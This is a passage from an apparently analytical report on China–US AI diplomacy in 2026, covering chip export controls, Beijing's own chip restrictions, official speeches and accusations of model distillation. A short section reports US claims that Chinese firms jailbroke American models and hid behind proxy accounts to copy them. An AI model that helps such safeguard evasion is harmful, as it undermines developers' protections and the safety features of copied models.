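The opening closely follows Guo's answer of 19 May and seems to copy his Chinese wording. If it does, the Chinese text helps explain why the English versions of his answer differ. The verb for what the presidents agreed to do is 开展 (*kaizhan*), which can mean "launch" or "hold", so the difference between those words in the English versions probably arose in translation. The phrase for what AI should serve means "the progress of human civilization", as in Xinhua's version, rather than "social progress", as in the ministry's. The People's Daily also mentions the constructive China–US relationship of strategic stability, which Guo had not connected to the dialogue, and describes joint work on AI as a way of carrying out what the presidents agreed.

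The commentary argues that the two countries have shown they can work together on AI. It recalls that Kissinger often called US–China cooperation especially important for global challenges such as AI. It also cites the regular Track 2 meetings and the 2024 UN resolutions, for which each country co-sponsored the other's text.

The record supports the UN and Track 2 examples, but the list is incomplete. It omits the 2024 Geneva meeting, the only official AI talks the two governments had held, and the statement on nuclear weapons that Xi and Biden made in Lima, which would have been the strongest example. Tact toward Trump may explain why the commentary leaves out his predecessor's agreements, though the UN resolutions also date from Biden's presidency. A simpler explanation for omitting Geneva is that the meeting achieved little.

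The People's Daily mentions the United Nations only as the place where this earlier cooperation happened. It calls for a global framework of rules and standards with broad support, and says that China will work toward it with other countries, "including the US". It does not call the UN the main channel, although the Chinese side had done so in Geneva.

The third paragraph, on what China and the United States could gain, argues that they emphasize different things in research, application and regulation, so their experience is complementary "to a certain degree". Its sources are mostly American: ABC reporters who rode in a driverless car in Beijing, a Fox News host who bought sausages from a robot, and an article on *MIT Technology Review*'s website. Lowy Institute's *Behind Zhong Sheng pseudonym* describes the same practice in the 2025 commentaries on tariffs, which quoted American experts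 to argue that Trump's policies were hurting the United States. Kewalramani adds that Beijing always publicizes such brief visits but seldom appreciates sustained reporting by journalists who live in China, citing the expulsion of Vivian Wang of *The New York Times*.

The commercial examples in the fourth paragraph are more substantial. According to the commentary, China holds the most AI patents in the world, and its cheap open-source models attract attention everywhere. Nvidia, Microsoft and AMD all do business with China's AI industry, and Lenovo and Nvidia have launched an "AI Cloud Super Factory". These are good examples of companies profiting from each other, but they are much weaker evidence that two governments can manage the dangers of AI, which was Bessent's reason for wanting talks.

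The argument from complementary strengths may also weaken over time, judging by an August interview with Cai Cuihong, the Fudan scholar who had set conditions for the dialogue in May. In *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, 2026), Cai accepts that American companies focus more on frontier models and Chinese ones more on using AI in industry. But she thinks the two paths are converging, as the United States builds data centers and power grids and tries to bring AI into manufacturing, while China strengthens its basic research, frontier models and chips. If she is right, the two countries will have less to offer each other and more to compete over.

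### The complaint and the slogans

In its fifth paragraph, the commentary calls competition over AI "natural" as long as it stays healthy. This is in tension with an earlier sentence that asks both sides to rise above thinking in terms of competition. The paper's English version, published on 4 June, removes the tension by changing the earlier sentence, and it departs from the Chinese in other places too.

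| Point in the argument | Kewalramani's translation | The paper's English version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What both sides should get past | "the mindset of competition and confrontation" | "zero-sum thinking and confrontation" |
| What the US has introduced | "protective measures" | "restrictive measures" |
| What the world does not want, besides an Iron Curtain | "AI enclosures" | "isolated regional AI blocs" |
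| What China hopes the US will do | "move toward China" | "work with China" |

"Protective" hints at protectionism, with Washington shielding its own companies from competitors in the name of security. "Enclosures" recalls landowners fencing off common land, so the Chinese phrase is an accusation that somebody is grabbing what belongs to everyone, whereas "blocs" only describes a division. "Move toward China" sounds more one-sided than the original 相向而行, a stock diplomatic phrase for two sides moving toward each other.

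The People's Daily complains that "certain people on the US side" treat AI as a zero-sum game and turn it into a political tool and a weapon. It groups limits on investment, export controls on chips and controls on cloud computing under the phrase "small yard, high fence", and argues that such measures go against the "objective laws" of technological development and harm companies in both countries. It also says China will defend its right to development against "suppression and containment".

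The commentary blamed "certain people" and so avoided criticising Trump, who had relaxed one of the chip controls in December. But the attitude was not confined to one faction. Fudan University's researchers quote Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, as saying after the summit that it would be "dumb" to sell cutting-edge technology to a country that could copy it and "leapfrog" the United States. Bessent had talked about the American lead in similar terms.

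The 1 June issue of *People's Daily* also carried an article by Li Lecheng, China's minister of industry, on "future industries", including robots that run on AI. Li called these industries "strategic terrain" that China must contest, and argued that whoever takes the initiative in them will hold the initiative in global competition.

The last paragraph contains the two phrases that foreign reports picked up. It says that the world does not want an "AI Iron Curtain" and that AI should become a "new frontier" of cooperation between China and the United States. Ambassador Xie had expressed both ideas in his *Newsweek* interview in May and repeated them later in June. The repetition suggests they were agreed official language by then, although the *People's Daily* could also have taken them from the interview, which was well publicized.

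Neither phrase gives the dialogue an agenda. The commentary defines the two countries' greatest shared interest as making sure that AI is "for good" and benefits all humanity, a sentence the editors also printed above the article. American officials would probably not object to it. But the commentary refers only to unspecified "risks and challenges" and does not mention hackers, terrorists, biological weapons or loss of control, so it doesn't show whether Beijing accepted Bessent's idea of a protocol against non-state actors.

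### What the United States restricted in mid-2026

The rules on chips were the most developed of the three kinds of measure in the commentary. The United States has controlled exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. As of June 2026, it banned sales of Nvidia's best processors, the Blackwell series, but it had allowed sales of the older H200 since December 2025. That was a large concession, because the H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip Nvidia could previously sell in China. The US government takes 25 percent of the proceeds from H200 sales, according to a Chinese-language report by the German broadcaster DW (2026).

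The rules depend on who owns a buyer as well as where it is located. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to Malaysia or Singapore. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved part of this requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a much larger worldwide licensing system. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule. As the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* (2026), the announcement left companies unsure whether the older requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department said in guidance that it did.

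Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's State Department, said Chinese companies had been buying restricted chips through this gap, "very likely at scale" and legally. The guidance lets data centers keep using the chips they already have, which he took as an admission that such shipments had happened. Nvidia said the guidance matched its existing practice of getting licenses for sales to Chinese-owned companies (both statements are in Al Jazeera's *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms*).

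The guidance came out within hours of the commentary, so the commentary can hardly have been a response to it. China's Commerce Ministry responded to the guidance on 4 June, when its spokesperson, He Yongqian, said that American "abuse of export controls" had seriously undermined the world's chip supply chains, according to Xinhua's *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains* (2026). GMT8 Press' *US abuse of export controls has disrupted the global semiconductor supply chain* gives a fuller version of the reply, in which the ministry also urged Washington to stop "discriminatory measures". Chinese experts quoted on the website of CCPIT, China's trade promotion council, predicted that the guidance would hurt American companies and speed up China's own development.

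The investment limits were narrower. A Treasury rule in force since January 2025 forbids some American investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum computing or certain AI systems, and requires investors to report others. Cai says the Treasury's concern is whether American capital and financial services would help China develop sensitive technologies. Beijing had also restricted investment, most recently by blocking Meta's purchase of a Chinese-founded AI company.

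The complaint about cloud computing was the least well founded. American rules mainly governed who could buy the chips. A Chinese company could still rent computing time on them in data centers abroad, and Washington did not substantially restrict this until November 2026. Chinese scholars were already worried about such restrictions. Cai had warned in May against using AI security to justify restricting cloud services, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

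More restrictions were on the way. Fudan's researchers mention the MATCH Act, a bill in Congress to bring allied countries' controls on chipmaking equipment into line with American ones. They also cite a White House memorandum on "distillation", or training one model on the outputs of another. Washington accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. The researchers see the H200 decision as a compromise, not a softening of American policy.

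### The arguments over the controls

American officials and experts defend the chip controls on two grounds, one of them military. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters that chip sales could help China with weapons design, military planning, autonomous weapons and surveillance. Reuters also found from tender documents that four Chinese universities had bought sensitive servers made by the American company Super Micro, and that two more, including one with military links, had tried to, as DW recounts. Servers that train chatbots can also be used for military research, and the seller has little control over them after delivery.

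The other ground is the American lead in AI, which Rubio and Bessent both defended openly. During the summit, Anthropic made the argument in more detail in a report that Fudan's researchers summarize. The company argued that advanced chips remain essential for training the best models, and that Chinese laboratories could come within a few months of American ones by exploiting loopholes in the controls, renting computing power abroad and distilling American models. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in the controls as well as a security argument for them.

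The charge of zero-sum thinking fits the goal of keeping a lead fairly well, since only one side can have a lead, but it doesn't answer the military argument. A government can believe that both countries would gain from AI in medicine or industry and still refuse to sell chips that might end up in a weapons laboratory. The People's Daily commentary never addresses this argument and treats all the measures as politics.

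Cai makes a better case against the controls than the commentary does. She argues that the "small yard" kept growing as Washington added chipmaking equipment, software and high-bandwidth memory to the list, and that the controls failed to stop Chinese models from approaching the frontier, citing the open-weight model Kimi K3. But she acknowledges that Kimi K3's developers place it behind the strongest American models, and she doesn't think that pressure automatically makes Chinese AI stronger. She says that if the pressure leads only to duplicated effort and inferior substitutes, it could make the gap permanent.

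Cai's point about Kimi K3 is suggestive at best, because nobody can observe how good Chinese models would have been without the controls. Chip orders are more direct evidence that the controls put China at some disadvantage. DW reported in January 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s at $27,000 each, about $54 billion worth, when Nvidia had 700,000 in stock.

Some Americans who want to stay ahead of China still favor selling it chips. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, argued that sales would weaken Chinese chipmakers by giving them less reason to catch up with Nvidia. Chip companies add that a ban reduces their revenue and their influence over technical standards. The commentary's claim that controls hurt businesses in both countries is therefore plausible. Fudan's researchers report that China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from more than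 20 percent to around 5 percent. American rules were not the only cause.

### Beijing's own limits on American chips

Kewalramani's main objection is that the commentary attacks American chip controls but leaves out that Beijing itself has been keeping Chinese companies from buying American chips.

A good deal of evidence supports this, most of it from unnamed sources. DW reports that Beijing had in effect barred the H20 since August 2025. The following month, China's internet regulator told Alibaba and other companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of these chips.

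After Trump allowed sales of the H200, Chinese officials told customs agents in January 2026 that the chip was not permitted and told companies not to buy it unless necessary, according to a Reuters report reposted by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The exceptions under discussion were for research and universities. In late February a US Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)).

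The summit did not change this. On 15 May, the last day of Trump's visit, China stopped granting import permits for the RTX 5090D V2, a gaming card that Chinese AI companies had been using in place of better chips. The Next Web's *China blocks NVIDIA’s RTX 5090D V2 imports*, citing the *Financial Times*, describes the decision as part of a wider instruction to China's largest AI companies to stop buying Nvidia processors because Huawei and Cambricon now made comparable ones. A week later Nvidia said it was still uncertain whether it would sell H200s in China, even though its chief executive had traveled with Trump (Caixin's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026)).

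Trump said that China had not approved H200 purchases "because they chose not to" and because "they want to develop their own". Greer also said that the decision was China's, in Bloomberg's *Greer* (2026).

China has said almost nothing publicly about its policy. When AFP asked on 29 January about reports that China had approved some H200 purchases for the first time, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that the ministry had already responded "on multiple occasions" and referred the reporter to "competent authorities" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on January 29, 2026*, 2026). At the time of The Next Web's report, the customs administration had not published a notice about the gaming card either. Beijing avoided defending a policy that would be awkward to explain alongside its complaints about American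 controls.

Fudan's researchers offer a defense that officials did not, arguing that the American conditions put Chinese buyers off and that blaming the buyers "risks mistaking effect for cause". They say that paying the US government a share of each sale would mean accepting that Washington can extract money from China's computing infrastructure, and that sending the chips through the United States for testing raises fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. They also note that Chinese chips made up more than 41 percent of AI chip shipments in China in 2025, which makes it easier to refuse American ones.

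This explanation is reasonable for the H200 but works less well for the other chips. Nvidia designed the RTX Pro 6000D and the 5090D V2 to stay within American limits, so the special conditions on the H200 cannot explain why Beijing stopped those two. A wish to protect Chinese chipmakers explains all these cases more simply. Beijing may also have been bargaining. Reva Goujon, an analyst at the consultancy Rhodium Group, said in January that Beijing wanted bigger concessions on technology controls around Trump's visit, which was then planned for April.

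The two positions are not strictly contradictory. China can object to American export controls on principle, or want Blackwell chips and chipmaking equipment, and still turn down older chips that come with conditions. Fudan's researchers say that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access. But the commentary argues that trade barriers harm companies in both countries, and Beijing's own barriers do that too. The commentary even cites Nvidia's business in China as proof of what cooperation can achieve, two weeks after Beijing had reportedly blocked another Nvidia product. Kewalramani's objection is therefore strong, though it doesn't show that the American controls are justified.

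### A condition or a complaint

The more important question for the talks was whether the writers were making an end to the controls a condition of the dialogue. The research firm Trivium China thought they were setting conditions, and headlined its 3 June analysis *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026). Kewalramani's own headline, which includes the words "US Must Remove Barriers to AI Cooperation", suggests a similar reading. Tian read the text more mildly, as an argument that competition and cooperation can coexist, and as an extension to AI of Beijing's old criticism of "small yard, high fence".

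The wording favors Tian's reading. The People's Daily treats the dialogue as something the presidents have already agreed, and it describes the restrictions as obstacles to "cooperation", a broader term than dialogue. It does not say that talks will wait until Washington lifts any of them. It closes with the "hope" (期待) that the United States will strengthen dialogue, manage competition and cooperate. The nearest thing to a condition is the phrase "on the basis of mutual respect", which is part of the passage about complementary strengths.

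According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, China had combined talks with complaints before, in Geneva, and this annoyed some Americans.

Later Chinese texts were blunter. People's Daily's *AI for good* (2026), published on the newspaper's website on 25 June, accused American institutions, technology companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and "deliberately erecting barriers to cooperation" despite what the presidents had agreed, but set no explicit condition for talks. On 30 August, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV did so, demanding proof that American AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits before any "substantive" discussions, as reported in Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Chinese state media can state terms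 plainly when they want to, and the 1 June commentary contains nothing comparable.

The talks went ahead in September with the chip controls still in place. If Beijing had privately made lifting them a condition for meeting, it dropped that condition. Trivium's reading could still be right in a weaker sense, that the controls would limit how much the two sides could achieve once they met. Cai expected such limits in August, when she said that advanced chips were unlikely to become a focus of cooperation in the near term and recommended work on shared risks that would not require either country to open up its most sensitive technologies.

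## What Chinese diplomats said in the rest of June 2026

By early June, Chinese officials had settled on a set of phrases about AI, and diplomats used them with several audiences over the next three weeks. They said little about the planned dialogue with Washington. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson did not mention it on 5 June, nor did the consul general in New York on 9 June, and the ambassador mentioned it only briefly on 17 June.

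### Mao Ning's answer of 5 June

On 5 June CCTV asked Mao Ning, another ministry spokesperson, about Western reports that the AI race had become a contest between China and the United States and would probably split technology into blocs. The reporter added that companies from the two countries were working together on general-purpose models and robots, and that many people wanted more such cooperation. Mao did not mention the dialogue that the presidents had agreed on three weeks earlier, although the question gave her an easy opportunity to do so.

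In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), Mao replied that AI should not belong to major countries, still less be "dominated by contest and rivalry". She then listed Chinese projects that are open to every country: the Global AI Governance Initiative, the World AI Conference, which China has held for eight consecutive years, and a proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. She ended by promoting the next conference, in Shanghai in July.

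The ministry's transcript quotes Mao as calling AI "a new frontier for all humanity", which sounds like the slogan from the 1 June commentary. The resemblance is probably an accident of translation. *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (Xinhua, 2026) gives the phrase as "a new challenge", and *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (Zhao, 2026) gives it as "a new issue that humanity must face together". Both versions suggest that Mao used an ordinary word for a task or problem. Even in the ministry's version, the frontier is for all humanity, whereas the commentary meant cooperation between two countries.

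The versions also differ on whether Mao was objecting to competition itself. The ministry's version has "contest and rivalry" and Zhao's has "competition and confrontation", but Xinhua's mentions only confrontation. Xinhua's wording is the easiest to reconcile with *People's Daily*, which had called healthy competition "natural" four days earlier.

Mao's line about major countries fits a little awkwardly with Guo's statement of 19 May, which described China and the United States as "two leading AI powers". Beijing wants equal standing with Washington when the two governments talk, but it also wants to speak for countries that worry about two powers settling everything between them, and Mao was addressing those countries.

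### A business dinner and a UN meeting

Chen Li, China's consul general in New York, spoke on 9 June at a dinner for the China-US Business Leaders Roundtable. The Yabuli China Entrepreneurs Forum hosted it, and more than 50 Chinese and American business leaders attended, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Consul General in New York Chen Li Attends the Dinner Banquet* (2026).

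Chen spoke about what the summit meant for companies. He called the new formula of strategic stability the meeting's most important political result, and spent much of his time on two bodies the presidents had agreed to set up, a board of trade and a board of investment. He hoped these would turn economic relations from a "black box" into something manageable and predictable. He did not mention the AI dialogue. He mentioned AI once, listing it with the green economy, clean energy and modern services as a field where the potential for cooperation is "boundless".

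In *Remarks by Chinese Consul General in New York Chen Li*, Chen (2026) wanted "guardrails" in the form of regular talks that would protect trade and investment from politics. This was far from the American account, in which Bessent had used the word in May to mean limits on dangerous AI models. Chen also welcomed a ceiling on tariffs that would cap costs in "non-sensitive areas", which presumably leaves out advanced chips.

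Chinese diplomats did talk about the dangers of AI at the United Nations that month. On 15 June Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, addressed an informal UN exchange on AI in the military. According to Fudan University's (2026) summary, Shen regarded the military use of AI as an irreversible trend, argued that using it responsibly mattered for the common security of humanity, and said that China gives priority to preventing risks. Two speeches are not much to generalize from, but the contrast between them fits the rest of June, when Chinese officials discussed security with the whole UN membership and commerce with Americans.

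### Xie Feng at the business council's gala

Ambassador Xie gave the month's most important speech on 17 June, at the US-China Business Council's annual gala in Washington. Chinese news outlets published the speech's passage on AI two days later, and the news site Jiemian credited the embassy as the source.

Xie began by saying that AI and other new technologies were profoundly changing economies, people's lives and how societies are governed. He said their development had to be orderly, serve good ends and benefit everyone. He then ruled out several things, from least to most serious.

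| Xie's phrase | Literal meaning | What he probably had in mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 放任自流、野蛮生长 | Left to drift, growing wild | Companies developing AI without rules |
| 跑马圈地 | Galloping out to stake off land | A rush to seize markets or technology before others can |
| 再设"铁幕" | Setting up another "iron curtain" | American restrictions that divide the world into blocs |
| "AI版星球大战" | An "AI version of Star Wars" | An arms race |

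After these warnings, he said that China and the United States, as the world's leading AI powers, could complement each other and both gain, and that "we" should make good use of the intergovernmental dialogue on AI. He called business the "main force" of AI innovation and said it should play a constructive part by breaking through barriers in technology, markets and industry. He said AI would then become a new frontier for the two countries' cooperation and a new "ladder" for human innovation.

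Much of this came from Xie's *Newsweek* interview in May and from the *People's Daily* commentary. The land grab is close to the commentary's "AI enclosures", and the iron curtain and Star Wars were already in the interview. The warning about unchecked growth applies to companies as well as governments. Chinese officials have used the same expression at home about internet firms and investors who expanded faster than regulators could follow. The warning is also the closest the passage comes to AI safety. In May Xie had talked about unprecedented risks and checking the brakes before setting off, but neither idea is in the June passage.

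The two outlets that carried it emphasized opposite messages in their headlines. The financial news service Yicai used the references to wild growth and the land grab, while Jiemian used those to the new frontier and the ladder.

The sentence on the dialogue gives no date, agenda or names, although the window Bessent had given for the first meeting had opened five days earlier. Xie called the dialogue a "mechanism" (机制), which suggests a series of meetings rather than one. The two sides had not yet met under it, so "good use" was a statement of intent.

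Elsewhere in the speech, Xie credited the summit with building "new platforms for dialogue", and he named the boards of trade and investment together with the AI dialogue (Xu, 2026, *Chinese Ambassador Xie Feng calls for a new chapter*). According to China News Service, a state news agency, his reason was that the new platforms would strengthen the institutions behind economic cooperation. Xie thus presented the AI dialogue mainly as good for business. Bessent had also grouped AI with trade and investment, but he wanted the AI talks for security reasons.

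The boards already had tariff cuts to work on. The two governments were negotiating reciprocal cuts covering $30 billion, and Xie told his listeners that the figure could double or increase tenfold. He invited them to send in suggestions. An executive in the room could lobby to get a product on the tariff list, but had nothing comparable to lobby for in the AI dialogue.

### Why Xie chose this audience

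About 450 executives, diplomats, American officials and scholars attended the gala. The council represents leading US companies that operate in China, and 82 percent of the members it surveyed in 2025 had made a profit there the year before. Members named trade policy and tariffs as their main worries. These companies are about the most useful American allies Beijing has, because they lose money when relations get worse and have the standing in Washington to argue against new restrictions.

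Chinese leaders have cultivated the council for years. At its December 2023 gala, with Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen in the audience, the ambassador opened by reading a congratulatory letter from Xi Jinping (Xie 2023, *Share in new opportunities from openness and development*). At the 2025 gala he noted that the council's chair had joined Xi's meeting with international business figures in Beijing (Xie 2025, *Recalibrate the Direction of China-U.S. Relations and Forge ahead Braving the Waves*). In 2026 he asked members for five things, according to the technology site TMTPost. One was to become "frontrunners" in scientific innovation between the two countries, and he discussed AI under that heading.

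Xie also said, according to China News Service, that export controls, limits on investment, antitrust investigations and "blacklists", such as the American list of companies with military ties, should not be used to suppress Chinese firms. In the same speech he repeated what Beijing calls its four red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and political system, and its right to development. The *People's Daily* commentary had tied American technology restrictions to that last right. Xie instead put export controls among the "reasonable concerns" of Chinese companies, to be settled soon, rather than saying they crossed a red line. That is a much milder complaint, which American executives could take up without seeming to speak for Beijing.

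The American ambassador to China, David Perdue, sent a video message to the same dinner. According to Xu, Perdue talked about fairer trade, smaller deficits, jobs, regulatory restrictions and the danger of depending on a single source of supply. Xu does not report any mention of AI.

The speech also did not acknowledge that American companies want different things in AI, which limits how far an appeal to business can work. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, but the laboratories that build the leading models, a large part of Xie's "main force", compete with Chinese ones. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had formed their own joint mechanism to stop Chinese firms from copying their models.

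### The older warning against "new disruptions"

Xie had given the same council a blunter warning on 3 November 2025, four days after Xi and Trump met in Busan, South Korea. Speaking by video link to its conference in Shanghai, he said it would be unacceptable to "say one thing but do another" or to "cause any new disruptions", according to *China, US must take action after Xi-Trump summit, avoid 'new disruptions'* (Vanessa Cai, 2025).

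This warning was about trade. Negotiators had reached a truce in Kuala Lumpur, and the presidents had endorsed it in Busan. Under its main terms, as Zhao Huanxin reported in *China Daily*, the United States would cut its fentanyl-related tariffs on China from 20 to 10 percent and suspend a further 24 percent tariff for a year, while China would adjust its countermeasures. The governments did not agree to an AI dialogue until the following May, so the phrase cannot have referred to it.

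In the published accounts of his June speech, Xie used a different expression, saying that both sides should "remove interference and obstacles" (排除干扰和障碍). A translator might well use "disruptions" for 干扰, but Xie was talking about the whole relationship, and AI was a small part of the speech. He also said that the new relationship was "not a slogan" and that both sides should lengthen the list of things they cooperate on and shorten the list of problems.

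The demand in both speeches is that Washington stick to what the two leaders had agreed. Compliance was easier to judge in November, because the truce had percentages and dates in it and anybody could see whether a new tariff broke it. On AI, the presidents had agreed only that their governments would talk, so an American official could publicly accuse Chinese companies of theft or tighten a chip rule without breaking that agreement. Chinese writers who complained later in June that Americans were defying the leaders' consensus were appealing to its spirit rather than its terms.

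### The article of 25 June

The complaint appeared on the *People's Daily* website on 25 June, in an English article by Cui Yige for a column called "Clued-in". As a reporter's piece based on interviews with four Chinese experts, it ranks below the Zhong Sheng commentary, but its tone is much angrier. People's Daily Online opens with the presidents' agreement to hold a dialogue, then says that "despite this consensus" Americans have "recently" been smearing China's AI industry.

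The article gives four examples:

- Build American AI, an advocacy group, had hired a marketing firm to pay social media influencers. They were to praise American AI and present China's as a threat to security, privacy, jobs and children. The American journalist Taylor Lorenz exposed the campaign in early May.
- Western media and think tanks had been warning of a "China Shock 2.0", meaning that China's high-tech industries threatened other economies.
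- Anthropic had accused Chinese companies of obtaining its data illegally.
- Members of Congress had introduced the SIRA Act, which would restrict cooperation with Chinese research institutions.

The dates are a problem for the argument. Lorenz's report came out before the summit and Anthropic made its accusation in February, so neither can have defied an agreement that did not exist yet. The word "smear" also predates the summit. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) reports that spokesperson Guo used it on 24 April about American claims of AI theft, calling them "utterly groundless" and urging Washington to stop "technological coercion".

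A better example of a new barrier after the summit came in June, when the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it took the models offline everywhere. Wang and Zhang (2026) recounted this in *China Daily* the next day, in *Governance walls shouldn't hold back the future of AI*, and called such restrictions "naive and futile". The order shut out America's allies as well as China.

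The four examples are also quite different. Paying influencers to frighten people about China comes fairly close to a smear. An economic forecast and a bill in Congress are ordinary parts of public debate, though they can be wrong or harmful. Anthropic's claim is an allegation of fact, and the article does not address whether it is true.

Some of the experts quoted were more conciliatory than the article itself. Chen Qi of Tsinghua University considered American concerns "understandable" given the differences between the two political systems, and suggested starting with cooperation in non-sensitive areas. Li Yan, of the think tank CICIR, accused some Americans of stretching the idea of national security, but also described the misuse of large AI models as a new risk that all countries share. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law added misinformation, algorithmic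 discrimination and the "potential autonomous risks" of AI. The full text of the article, which East View Press reprinted, mentions more specific dangers than Guo, Mao or Xie had since the summit. Bessent, too, had wanted to talk about the misuse of powerful models.

The article ends by saying that the new relationship with the United States "is not a slogan" and means moving in the same direction. Xie had said nearly the same thing at the gala eight days earlier.

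### The American answer

The accusation with the most serious consequences was that Chinese entities were distilling American models on a large scale. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, made it in the White House memorandum of 23 April, citing information held by the US government (Reuters' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models* (2026)). According to a Reuters report, the State Department then told American missions around the world to spread the message. Science and Technology Daily's *U.S. 'Distillation' Hype on China's AI Is Absurd* (2026) attacked that report on 18 May, the day before Guo announced the dialogue.

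Chinese writers reply, correctly, that distillation is a normal technique that everybody in the industry uses, but this doesn't address the main American objection. Kratsios objected to the methods Chinese companies allegedly used, which were proxy accounts that hid their identity and "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports a second White House concern, that copied models could lose the originals' safety features. Washington planned to share intelligence with American companies and help them defend themselves. Kratsios also warned that Washington would be "taking action to protect American innovation", as quoted in AFP's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (2026).

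On this account, reporting a theft is not a smear, and the Chinese companies are the ones putting cooperation at risk. The American case is weakened because the April memorandum referred to government information that outsiders could not inspect, and Reuters thought it appeared to rest on the suspicions of American AI companies. Those companies may well be right, since they can see how their own models are being used, but they also compete with the firms they accuse.

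Americans had also made accusations about Chinese propaganda. Two weeks before Cui's article, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. If OpenAI identified the accounts correctly, people in China were secretly trying to influence Americans' views on AI while Chinese media complained about an American influence campaign. The report does not rebut Lorenz's findings about Build American AI, and both campaigns may have been real.

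The argument over distillation grew sharper in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Kratsios said that Moonshot had built it by distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 and had an elaborate internal system for avoiding detection. Moonshot credited its own architectural improvements. Bessent, who was supposed to be preparing for talks with Beijing, said that the United States supports open-source AI but that open source is no license to steal. He threatened financial sanctions and listing on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would cut a company off from American technology. DW reported all these statements.

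In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries. These claims are compatible, but the ministry would hardly need the second if the first were secure.

On 8 September the US cyber defense agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other leading Chinese laboratories by name of AI theft, and Beijing again called the charge "groundless", according to AFP's *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'* (2026). Less than two weeks later, Xinhua reported that the two governments had held their first talks.

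## July to September 2026: the UN position and the first talks

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Two months after the Beijing summit, the two governments had still not held their dialogue. Xi Jinping made his main statement on AI that summer at an international event, the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He opened it on 17 July with a speech on building a "just and equitable" system of global AI governance. The leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand also spoke, as did UN Secretary-General António Guterres. Because it came from Xi himself, the speech carries more authority than anything the Foreign Ministry's spokespeople had said about AI since May.

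People's Daily (2026) printed the Chinese text in its overseas edition the next day. Xi began with the 1956 Dartmouth conference in New Hampshire, where a group of young researchers first proposed the idea of artificial intelligence. He then asked how people should get along with machines that have begun to think, and how to keep decisions safe once algorithms take part in them.

Xi made four points: openness, awareness of risk, learning between civilizations, and solidarity in governance. A ministry spokesperson summarized them the same day in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *Remarks by Sun Xiaobo, Coordinator for Artificial Intelligence Affairs* (Sun, 2026), a speech at a UN event in Xi'an in August, quotes Xi at greater length on each point.

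The point about risk is the most relevant to the talks with Washington. Xi wanted countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control at all times". In an August speech, Sun Xiaobo, who coordinates AI policy at the Foreign Ministry, said that some models could reportedly attack critical infrastructure and that countries should guard against "misuse and malicious use". Guo Jiakun had mentioned no risks on 19 May. Sun's remarks were much closer than Guo's to what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he was worried about, although Sun was speaking to a UN audience and did not mention the United States.

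Xi called for a governance framework "built on broad consensus" and warned against "new historical injustices" in AI. Sun said the world must not let "individual countries and a small number of enterprises" monopolize AI resources. He did not name any countries or companies, but American companies are the obvious candidates.

Xi also made promises to developing countries. Over five years, China would offer them 5,000 places in AI training programs and seminars, and would give 30 countries access to MAZU, an AI weather warning system. It would also work with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, to set up centers for applying AI. Beijing had given no such figures in its statements about the dialogue with Washington.

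The day before the speech, Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed an agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries signed as founding members, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. The organization was still a proposal when Mao Ning advertised it in June.

### What "main channel" means

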